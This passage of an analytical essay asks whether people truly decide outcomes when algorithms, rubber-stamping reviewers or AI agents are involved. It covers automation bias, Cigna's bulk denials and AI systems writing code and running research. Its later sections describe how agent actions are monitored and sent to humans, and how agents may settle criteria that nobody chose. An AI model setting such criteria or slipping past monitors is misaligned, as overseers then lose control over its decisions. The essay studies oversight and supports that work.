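Two models can make the same decision about every applicant while applying different criteria. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes a study of two credit-scoring models that gave identical predictions for everyone. Gender influenced one model's predictions, while the other model relied on variables such as income and tax history.

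### Language models

Seeds affect language models as well. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) took RoBERTa-large, an old and fairly small language model, and trained it further on each of 13 tasks with five different seeds. On a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the five versions had nearly the same accuracy, about 85%, but two versions gave different answers to about 5% of the questions on average. On another task the figure was 32%, but there the versions also differed noticeably in accuracy, so some seeds had produced worse models that a careful developer would have rejected.

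Larger models may be less sensitive to the random seed used in training. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word predictions of models trained from scratch with different seeds, at several stages of training. The predictions first became more alike and then grew apart. Those of the larger models slowly became more alike again, while those of the smaller models never did. Because the study measured next-word predictions, it is only indirect evidence about decisions on loans or benefits.

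A finished language model can also decide the same case differently depending on how it is worded. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, had complaints to a US financial regulator rewritten in 36 styles, which imitated writers of different ages, places, education and social status, with instructions to keep every fact. Three AI systems then chose a remedy for each version. In 2.6% to 6.3% of comparisons, two versions of the same complaint got different answers about whether to pay money. Some rewrites changed a relevant fact, but the instability remained among those that passed an independent check. All three systems responded at least 49 times as strongly to relevant facts as to style. Still, the developers presumably never intended phrasing to affect whether a complainant got a refund.

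Sometimes a model gives different answers to identical wording. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, put 500 hard legal questions to three leading models of 2024, 20 times each, with settings that should have made the answers as repeatable as possible. Claude 3.5 was inconsistent about who should win on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. *Street-Level AI* (2025) reports that, without explicit information about risk, two runs of one model could rank the same homeless households for help in very different orders.

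These results weaken the first step of the argument that design is enough, because a model that gives different answers to identical text doesn't assign a single outcome to each application it could receive. The cause may be technical, such as tiny rounding differences between the provider's servers, and a bank with its own hardware might be able to remove it. Each application would then have one fixed answer, but nobody would have chosen that answer over the alternative.

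### Rules that leave cases open

An older argument applies even to written rules. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly excludes a car, but whoever wrote it may never have thought about a child's electric toy car. Hart's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who make rules can't foresee every combination of facts.
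2. Their aims are therefore incomplete too. Until the toy car turns up, nobody has weighed the child's enjoyment against the quiet of the park.
3. When it does turn up, the words of the rule don't settle whether it may come in. Somebody has to choose between the competing considerations.
4. So in doubtful cases, applying a rule takes a judgement that its author hasn't made.

Hart thought people could settle everything beforehand only if the world had a limited number of features and they knew all of them. They could then apply rules mechanically, but he pointed out that our world isn't like this.

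Suppose an applicant normally earns €35,000 but has earned €14,000 this year because she is on parental leave. A clerk applying the written rule to refuse applicants with incomes below €20,000 might ask the manager which figure counts. The software uses the figure in the box marked "income in the last calendar year" and refuses her.

A defender of the design view can reply that whoever specified the box removed the doubt by replacing the bank's vague rule with a precise one that covers her. This is a good answer to what "income" means in the program but a weaker one to Hart's second step, since the programmer may have picked the calendar year only to match how the tax office reports income. Nobody at the bank considered whether people on parental leave are bad risks. The program always produces an outcome, even when its designers never reached a view on the case.

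How much a rule leaves open varies. Singh and Castillo needed to know which former inmates had reoffended, and the legal definition is complicated. For example, somebody who returns to prison for a crime committed before the first sentence hasn't reoffended. They turned the definition into a program and gave its results to specialists at the Catalan justice department, who corrected a sample and explained each mistake. They then revised the program and repeated this until its results fully matched the specialists' judgements. The final version reproduced the official classification of every release from 2010 to 2015. Writing the rule down took several rounds of human judgement, but the finished program left no case from those six years open. Designers with patience and access to experts can sometimes make Hart's doubtful cases rare.

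The 500 legal questions are at the other extreme, because Blair-Stanek and Van Durme took them from appeals on which the judges had split two to one. A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions and found no unsound analysis. The model had weighed the same arguments differently, as Hart would have expected reasonable judges to do. But a judge who chooses a side takes a position and signs it, while neither the model's developers nor the person who asked the question had taken a position on who should win.

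The philosopher Ronald Dworkin denied that judges have a free choice in hard cases, because he thought legal principles usually point to one right answer. If he was right, Hart exaggerated how much the law leaves open. But somebody would still have to work out what the principles require in a particular case, and whoever wrote the rule hasn't done that.

### The lottery reply

People who think design is enough can accept all this and reply that choosing to accept arbitrary outcomes is still a choice. Suppose a city has 60 places at a popular school and 100 children with equal claims to them, and it draws lots. Nobody picks the 40 children who miss out, but the city could not credibly tell their parents that no human was involved. Similarly, the bank knows that a model will misjudge some people for no good reason, and accepts this when it puts the model into use. *Systemizing Multiplicity*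 (2025) also compares a developer's design of a model to a coin flip, although it treats the comparison as a cause for concern.

The reply works for two of the three questions, since the city helped cause each result by choosing the lottery and has to answer for using one. It works less well on whether a human decided the case. The city decided that chance would pick the children, but it didn't decide that a particular girl would miss out. If her parents ask why she did, the city can only tell them that she lost the draw. The original argument was supposed to show that people at the bank chose to refuse this applicant, but the lottery comparison shows only that they chose a procedure that refused her.

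Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recount that James Shull, a judge in Virginia, settled a hard child custody case by tossing a coin. He did so knowingly, and the state's supreme court later held him accountable by permanently removing him from office. A human was plainly in the loop, but the parents didn't get the judgement about their child that they had come for.

The school lottery is also fairer than a random seed. Every child has a 60% chance, and a child who loses can enter a new draw next year. A seed is drawn once, and the result lasts as long as the bank keeps the model. An applicant who reapplies next month with the same file will be refused again, and if forty banks have bought the model, all of them may refuse her. Some groups are also more exposed to the draw than others. In one dataset that Marx and colleagues examined, on arrests for violent crime, models with nearly equal accuracy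 gave conflicting predictions for 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of white people.

### A lottery nobody knew about

Unlike the city, the bank may not have known that it was holding a lottery. Suppose a school means to admit the 60 children with the best exam marks, but a spreadsheet fault shuffles the marks among the children. The effect is the same as drawing lots, but the school chose to go by marks, not to hold a lottery. The bank is in a similar position with the applicants whose outcomes depend on the seed. It meant to refuse people because they were bad risks, and it believed that the people it refused were.

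The bank, unlike the school, knew that its model was wrong about 1,000 people in 10,000 and used it anyway, so a defender could object that it accepted the mistakes. But accepting an error rate doesn't mean agreeing to let a random seed determine who suffers the errors, because the rate doesn't show whether the seed matters. Two models with 90% accuracy may disagree about nobody or about 2,000 people. The bank could reasonably have assumed that the mistakes concerned people with misleading files, such as the applicant who had just left temporary work for a permanent post, and that any good model would make the same ones.

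The objection is stronger if the bank could easily have found out. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports that a small number of models gives a good estimate of how many people are affected, and that in one test a few models came close to the result from about two million. The models have to differ in their training data as well as their settings, which may explain why Marx and colleagues, who varied only the settings in their quick check, missed most of the disagreement. A software company could run this check on a simple loan model in an afternoon or two, so its ignorance would be hard to excuse. The bank's risk committee has a better excuse if nobody told it about seeds.

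However, even an inexcusable failure to find out is different from a choice. It may make the company negligent and so to blame for some of the refusals, but the company still believed it was selecting by risk and didn't decide to select by lot.

Once the bank knows which applicants are in dispute, it can try to reduce the number of disputes. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) offers ways to do this, such as finding pairs of models that disagree about similar people and correcting whichever predictions turn out to be biased. The bank could also look for an equally accurate model that treats groups more equally. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that an American lender may be liable for discrimination if a rejected applicant can produce such a model.

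Singh and Castillo propose giving each inmate the lowest score from any of the models, on the principle that doubt should favour the accused. Compared with their ordinary models, this cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly marked as likely to reoffend from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders the system missed from 17% to 31%. A bank following the same approach would approve anyone whom at least one good model would approve. The case for this is weaker with loans, because a borrower who defaults may be worse off than if the bank had refused the loan.

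If the bank learns about the disputed applicants and keeps its single model anyway, the lottery reply applies fully, because the bank has knowingly left their outcomes to a random seed. That is still a general decision about all of them. To decide any one applicant's case individually, someone would have to read her file. The bank could arrange this by sending the loan officer the disputed applications instead of those nearest to 10%.

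## Whether a person who signs off is deciding

If the bank sends the disputed applications to the loan officer, those applicants' letters will need her signature. But the bank could also require a signature from a clerk who never reads the letters, so requiring hers doesn't mean that she decides. Anyone who thinks that designing the system can't count as a human decision about these applicants still has to show that the officer makes one. Likewise, anyone who relies on a person to approve an AI agent's actions has to show that the person is deciding.

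### What would count as deciding

To decide a case, the officer needs time to consider it, information beyond the model's answer, and the authority to choose a different outcome. The legal tests of human involvement require much the same. But an officer who has all of these can still sign without looking at the files. If she is really deciding, what she finds in them should change some outcomes.

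She can agree with the model about an applicant and still have decided the case herself. If she reads the file, finds nothing in the applicant's favour and signs the refusal, she has made a decision, as has a second doctor who confirms a diagnosis. She differs from the clerk because she would have approved the loan if she had found a good reason in the file. Nobody can tell this from a single refusal, but the bank could look at her record over many files. It could also slip in test files with known mistakes and count how many she catches, as airports test X-ray screeners by adding images of weapons to the bags on their screens.

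### An officer who follows the model 97% of the time

Suppose the software suggests an outcome for each of the officer's 1,000 files. The suggestion is wrong for 200 of them, meaning a careful reader of the whole file would have chosen the other outcome. The officer follows the suggestion in 97% of the files.

She therefore departs from it in 30 cases, so she changes at most 30 outcomes. Even if every departure corrects a mistake, 170 mistakes remain.

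The result may be worse, because she can also overrule a correct suggestion. If *c* of her 30 departures correct a mistake, the other 30 − *c* introduce one, leaving 200 − *c* + (30 − *c*) = 230 − 2*c* mistakes.

| Departures that correct a mistake | Departures that introduce a mistake | Mistakes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 170 |
| 15 | 15 | 200 |
| 6 | 24 | 218 |

The last row shows what the bank should expect if she picks the 30 files at random, since a fifth of the suggestions are wrong. She improves on the model only if more than half of her departures from its suggestions are right.

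Whether a 97% agreement rate is too high depends on how often the model is wrong. Out of 1,000 files, a perfect reviewer would follow the model's suggestion in 970 if it were wrong in 30, but in only 800 if it were wrong in 200. The bank could estimate the error rate by asking experienced officers to decide a random sample of files without seeing the model's suggestions.

The officer probably decided the 30 cases in which she overruled the model. It is much less clear that she decided the other 970. She may have read them all and missed things, or read only the few that caught her eye.

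### Why reviewers defer

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two kinds of error that automation bias can lead to. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system raised no alert, and a commission error when they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. The loan officer would make a commission error if she refused someone because of a high score even though a payslip in the file showed that the score was based on the wrong income.

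In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen describe an online experiment they ran in March 2019 to study how people use such scores. They built one model from the records of 206,913 loans and another from the records of criminal defendants. In the loans half, 732 people each read short profiles of 40 borrowers and estimated each borrower's risk of default, with a bonus for accuracy. In the other half, 1,156 people estimated whether defendants would miss their trial or be arrested again before it. Some participants worked alone, and others saw the model's estimate in one of five arrangements.

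Four of the five arrangements made people more accurate. The exception was the one in which participants learned the actual outcome after each estimate. But under every arrangement, people judged their own accuracy and the model's poorly, and they didn't adjust their reliance on the model to its performance. When assessing defendants, participants averaged 0.768 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the model averaged 0.803. Somebody who answered 30% for every defendant would have scored about 0.78, so the participants seem to have had little skill of their own to add.

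People did best when they made their own estimate before seeing the model's and could then revise it. The bank could copy this by asking the officer for a provisional decision before showing her the model's suggestion. The bank would then also have a record of what she first thought. If her provisional decisions differed from the model's in 200 files and her final ones in only 30, the bank would know that she had changed her decision to match the model's at least 170 times.

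Seeing a model's score can also change how much weight reviewers give to risk, which is a separate problem from following bad advice. In a later experiment with 2,140 members of the public, Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, separated this effect from changes in people's estimates of risk. Among people who thought an applicant for a government home improvement loan had the same chance of defaulting, those who had seen a model's score were more likely to refuse the loan. This caution reduced government aid in the experiment by 8.3%, even though the scores had made people's estimates of risk more accurate.

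Both experiments used members of the public, and professionals may behave differently. In the 2026 study by Lee and colleagues, the admissions officers read whole files, and the score they happened to see did not sway them on average.

### Policies that depend on reviewers

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that most of the evidence shows people can't provide the protection these policies are meant to ensure. The policies therefore make faulty systems look safe and shift the blame from the people who chose a system to the staff who operate it.

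Some of Green's evidence shows people deferring to models. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it, and explanations of a model's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Green thinks the problem comes partly from the task itself. An agency adopts a model because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to find the model's mistakes.

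Green also cites evidence from several American courts that gave judges risk scores in the hope of detaining fewer people before trial. The judges often overruled recommendations to release defendants, and studies found that they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green reasonably counts this as a failure of oversight. But the judges didn't simply sign whatever the computer suggested, so they clearly decided the cases. A person can therefore make a decision and make it badly, and an applicant who gets a human decision can't assume that it will be more accurate or more lenient than an automated one.

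Green wants institutions to take more responsibility. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing, with evidence that any planned human review works, and get public approval. These requirements would bring much more scrutiny to the general decision to use an algorithm and prevent the agency from relying on an untested reviewer, but they wouldn't guarantee that somebody considers each case.

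### When people and models do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The paper expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

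The combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

Two tasks from a single set of experiments illustrate this. The AI was right 73% of the time in both.

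| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. People who could barely spot fake reviews had no good way to tell which of the AI's answers to reject.

These experiments mostly predate current AI systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons,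 because most experiments didn't measure the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues themselves checked only 30 papers at each automated stage, and they acknowledge that the agents may have made undetected errors.

The newer review leaves out simple predictive models like the bank's, so the older evidence is still more relevant to loans. But both reviews suggest that if the officer judges risk less accurately than the model, the bank may make fewer mistakes by leaving her out. The applicants would then lose the person who considers their case. One way to reduce this conflict is to divide the work. In the newer review, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, though this is only a correlation. The model could estimate the risk, for instance, while the officer checks whether the facts in the file are right and whether anything unusual explains them.

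### Hotline staff who caught wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to see how real reviewers acted when a tool gave them wrong scores. Staff on the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave them a score from 1 to 20 for each report. People later discovered that the tool had been reading certain records as zero, so some of the scores staff saw were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the staff had done.

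The staff took the tool into account. Among reports with the highest recalculated risk, the share they investigated rose from 58% before its introduction to 71% afterwards. But they also used their own judgment. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated about 30% of reports overall and almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher. The social workers who then visited the families opened a case in more than half of these underestimated reports, compared with 15% of the others in that range. So the staff seem to have found families who needed help, not just guessed the correct score.

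Staff were not as good at correcting scores that were too high. The tool marked some reports for mandatory investigation, which staff could skip only with a supervisor's approval. They investigated 66% of all marked reports and 57% of those marked by mistake.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think several things helped. The staff had time to open the records behind the score, where the correct information was still there. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. The tool didn't explain its scores. An explanation might have revealed the fault, but it might also have tempted people to skip the records. A study of past events can't separate these causes, but they closely match the conditions of time, information and authority.

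Lack of experience is a worry for the future, because people hired after a tool arrives may never learn to work without it. The bank could have new officers spend their first six months deciding files without seeing the model's suggestions.

### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Many states require an insurer's doctors to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and regulators expect them to examine the patient's records. According to the extract that Consumer Action (2023) published, an algorithm looked for mismatches between a patient's diagnosis and the tests Cigna considered acceptable for it, and doctors then signed the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor quoted in Becker's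 *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* said, "We literally click and submit," and put the time at ten seconds for 50 denials.

Signing off on 300,000 denials takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each. If each took four minutes, the total would be 20,000 hours, or roughly ten years of one doctor's full-time work.

By the causal definition, the doctors were in the loop if no denial could go out without their signature. They presumably also had the authority to approve a claim. But nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so they can't have decided whether a particular patient needed a particular test.

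One defence of the practice is that reading the file would make no difference. If a test is never justified for a certain diagnosis, somebody made the medical judgement when they put that pair on the list, and each denial applies it. This is the view that design is enough, and it is sometimes reasonable. But then the company should say that it rejected the claim by rule, not that a doctor reviewed it. The defence also holds only if the claim lists every relevant diagnosis, and a patient may have had the test because of a second condition that appears only in her records.

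Cigna replied that it had created the system to approve claims for certain routine screenings faster, according to a later article that PNHP, an American doctors' organisation, reposted. Few people would want a doctor to spend four minutes on a payment that nobody disputes, but Cigna didn't explain in its reply why denials should be equally fast.

Congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers wrote to the company about the bulk denials. ProPublica reported that she cited figures for another kind of decision, refusals to approve a procedure in advance, which showed that about 80% of appealed refusals were reversed. She argued that if bulk denials were wrong at a similar rate, patients were paying for care that their insurance should have covered. The true error rate may be much lower, because people who appeal probably have better cases than those who don't.

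Patients also brought a proposed class action against Cigna. I. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, told The Hospitalist that they would probably have a hard time because the US Supreme Court had made class actions harder to bring. He added that Cigna would be under enormous pressure to settle if a court allowed the class action. In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed some of the claims and let others proceed.

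### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer who contributes little to an outcome may still get the blame for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

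The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018 is a common example. The car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, with an Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, at the wheel. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. It also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

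Vasquez could have braked, and federal investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision. In the seconds before it, she had more control over the car than anyone else at Uber. But she didn't control whether she worked alone or how the software treated a pedestrian outside a crossing. Uber's managers and engineers had chosen an arrangement that depended on a person staying alert for hours with almost nothing to do. The investigators named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety procedures and supervision as contributing factors, but the criminal case dealt only with her distraction.

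Green describes a similar pattern in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The software companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the chief said the technology hadn't failed. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated properly but thinks the chief and the companies are more responsible, because they chose to use such an unreliable system. At that error rate, officers are careless if they treat a match as proof, and the chief is also careless to let them work from matches without strict checks.

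The loan officer could end up in the same position. If an applicant complains about one of the 170 mistakes, the bank can show a refusal with the officer's name on it. She should answer for mistakes she had the time and information to catch. If the bank gave her two minutes for each file, the people who set that limit should answer for most of the rest.

### Strategic and practical decision-makers

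The strategic decision-maker who introduces a system, such as the bank's risk committee, may want something different from the practical decision-maker who handles the cases, such as the loan officer. The strategic decision-maker can then get its way without overruling anyone, because it controls the time allowed for each case, what the screen shows and the targets. According to the article that PNHP reposted, Cigna's dashboards from early 2022 allowed four minutes for a request for advance approval. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, recalled colleagues telling her that they couldn't do the work properly in that time. The doctors could still approve each request, but they had less opportunity to find a reason to. EviCore, a Cigna company that reviews such requests for many insurers, can change outcomes more directly. According to an article that Information for Practice reproduces,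 it can adjust an algorithm that insiders call "the dial" in ways that lead to more denials.

Practical concerns can also outweigh the case for letting a person decide. The judges who kept detaining people after their courts introduced risk scores to reduce detention were frustrating a policy that others had adopted. To leave the judges discretion, the courts had to accept this. Removing it would have given the courts the policy they wanted, but the judges would have had little say in the decisions they signed.

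An agency can become stricter without anyone deciding that it should, even when a person decides each case. In Green and Chen's experiment with home improvement loans, participants became more cautious merely because they saw a score. If the same thing happened in a real agency, aid would fall although the managers had only wanted better predictions and the staff believed they were judging cases as before.

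Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that discussions of oversight concentrate on the professional who uses the system. Ji argues that they should also cover whether the person affected can understand, question and reshape the decision. This matters here because the committee and the officer both work for the bank, and a compromise between them could leave the applicant no better off.

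The bank could let the committee decide how much to spend on exceptions and the officer decide who gets them. For example, the officer could hear objections from people the software had refused, and approve loans for up to 20 of them a month. By the bank's figures, a loan at 14% risk loses 0.14 × €9,000 − 0.86 × €1,000 = €400 on average, so 20 such loans would cost about €8,000 a month if the model's estimates were right. They would cost less if the officer could tell when the estimates were wrong.

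## Who sets the criteria when AI systems do part of the design

AI systems now write much of the code at some companies, produce and grade training examples, and plan their own work from a broad instruction. If the software company builds the bank's next loan model this way, the model may apply some criteria that nobody at either firm chose. Yet most critics of the view that a human is always in the loop accept its first premise, that people design every automated decision system.

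### Writing the code

In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. The share is probably far higher now. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure counts lines merged into production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have also claimed 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code.

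Both companies measured themselves, and both sell AI coding tools, so they have a reason to prefer a high number. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier version of the 90% claim. Shares elsewhere are lower, although the figures count different things and are only roughly comparable. Fortune (2026) cites a study in *Science* that found AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions US programmers put on the code-sharing site GitHub. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026), one of the 18 practitioners interviewed put the share at 22% of production code in his organisation, which makes crew-planning software for airlines.

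An AI system can write all the code for a lending system without setting its criteria. If it is told to "refuse everyone above 10%" and turns that rule into code, it hasn't set the threshold, just as a secretary who types a manager's letters hasn't decided what they say. But the AI system can end up setting criteria where its instructions leave gaps. If nobody tells it what to do when an applicant leaves the income box blank, it could treat the blank as zero, fill in the average income, or send the file to the loan officer, and its choice will affect who gets a loan. A human programmer might have chosen just as carelessly, but the bank could have asked her for her reasons.

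An engineer who reviews the code may notice that nobody decided how to treat the blank box and settle it herself, but this is less likely if she has thousands of lines to read. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck and that a Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it merges. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. That is a good reason to use it, but a bug is a departure from what somebody intended, and in this case nobody had an intention for the code to depart from.

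### Training on AI feedback

AI systems can also supply the examples and the grades from which another model learns. Suppose the bank wants a language model to read objections from refused applicants and recommend whether to reopen their cases. The software company could pay people to compare thousands of pairs of draft recommendations. In training on AI feedback, a second model makes most of these comparisons. Anthropic researchers published the best-known version in 2022 and called it constitutional AI. A simplified version for the bank would look like this:

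| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| 1. Write the principles, such as "Prefer the recommendation that takes new facts seriously" | People |
| 2. Collect sample objections | People write some, and a model generates the rest |
| 3. Draft two recommendations for each objection | The model in training |
| 4. Pick the better draft according to a principle | A grading model |
| 5. Fit a reward model, which learns to predict the grader's choices and can score any draft | A training program |
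| 6. Adjust the model in training so that its drafts score higher | A training program |
| 7. Test the result and decide whether to use it | People, perhaps with help from AI |

In the 2022 version, the model first criticised and rewrote its own answers, and the researchers trained it on the rewrites. They still used human comparisons to teach it to be helpful, but used AI comparisons to make it harmless.

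People still write the principles, some of the examples, the grader's instructions and the final tests. This might come to a few pages, while the grader gives 50,000 verdicts, and the principles won't settle all of them. Suppose an applicant writes that the debts on her record belong to her former husband, but she has no document to prove it. One principle favours taking new facts seriously and another favours asking for evidence. As with Hart's toy car, nobody has weighed the two considerations beforehand. The grader picks a draft, and the model learns from that choice and thousands like it.

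Designers already left some of the criteria to others when companies paid people to compare drafts. Those people filled gaps in the instructions with their own judgment, and the designers didn't choose their verdicts. AI feedback mainly replaces these graders, not whoever wrote the standard. The difference is that a company can ask a human grader what she was thinking, and a hundred human graders are unlikely to share the same blind spot.

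The company can also check a sample. If people read 500 of the 50,000 verdicts, a kind of mistake that affects one verdict in 100 should turn up about five times. A kind that affects one in 5,000 has only about a 10% chance of turning up, and it is likely to affect applicants with unusual circumstances.

### Agents that choose their own steps

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses its next step and acts on it, for instance by running code. Anthropic describes giving agents an open research problem, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but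 people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

Anthropic also took 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, showed its models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. But Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the separate model preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

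By Anthropic's broadest measure, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. This is the second-highest level on a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI. Claude at least "collaborates" on more than 90% of the work, doing large parts under close human direction. None of the work reaches the top level, at which, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system would find a problem, solve it and deploy the solution without anyone's involvement. Anthropic built the measure from its own Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to do the rating. Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't mean that Claude chose what to work on, because whoever wrote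 the prompt set the direction.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) makes a similar claim. It reports that the company now has an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also says that "People still set our research priorities" and that people judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's data, agents were doing more across the stages of research, including building datasets, but still rarely did high-level planning. These are also OpenAI's own measurements, and "setting priorities" could mean anything from choosing each experiment to approving a list once a quarter.

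The one outside check came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's estimate that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its guess that much of the speed-up came from AI. In a response reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He accepts that Anthropic's heavy redactions make the work harder to check. METR's conclusion, as he reports it, modestly supports the premise that people design these systems, or at least the most important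 parts of them.

### How often a person approves

People who let agents work alone often write a specification first, with a goal, a test of success and a rule for stopping. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, read 50 of these from a public catalogue. Human approval appeared in 36% of them, mostly before actions that were destructive, affected a live system, involved money or reached the outside world. In 78%, a person started the run. To judge success, half relied mainly on an automatic test, such as whether the code ran without errors, and 22% on another model's opinion. Only one relied mainly on a person's check. Macedo classified the specifications alone, and the catalogue isn't a random sample. The 36% counts specifications that ask for approval, so it doesn't show how often anyone refused.

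Having an AI agent ask for approval before risky actions is sensible, but it can leave out the choices that matter most for the criteria. An agent building the bank's model would ask before sending 9,000 letters, but it might not before defining "default" as 90 days late, because that deletes nothing, costs nothing and affects nobody until later. The health software that predicted cost instead of need went wrong at a similar step.

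Anthropic's figures show that few of its agents' actions can wait for a person, and software approves most individual steps. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time in August 2026 on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens. That month it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those go to a person. Engineers also supervise their own agents, so people see much more than those 50.

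A high approval rate wouldn't show that people were deciding, just as the loan officer's 97% agreement with her model didn't show that she was. Some coding agents have a setting that accepts every proposal automatically.

### The decision to start and deploy

Defenders of the view that a human is always in the loop can reply that somebody still typed the instruction, paid for the computers and put the result into use. For example, an AI agent cannot lend a bank's money until the bank allows it to. On this view, the process begins and ends with a human choice, however much of the work AI does.

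To test this, suppose the bank hands over a little more each year.

1. In the first year, AI writes the code, but the risk committee chooses the target, the features and the threshold.
2. In the second, AI also invents loan histories for the kinds of people the bank used to turn away, who are missing from its records. These histories contain assumptions about who would have repaid.
3. In the third, AI also grades the candidate models and picks the best.
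4. In the fourth, a manager types "cut losses on small loans without refusing too many good customers". An agent chooses everything, including the threshold, and the committee approves the result.

The reply holds up well on responsibility. People help cause the refusals in all four years, and the bank has to answer for all of them because it chose to make each handover. If anything, its duty to check grows, because a committee that deploys a model it hasn't examined is more plausibly reckless than one that built the model itself. Blame may be harder to divide as suppliers and their AI tools multiply, but that is the familiar problem of many hands.

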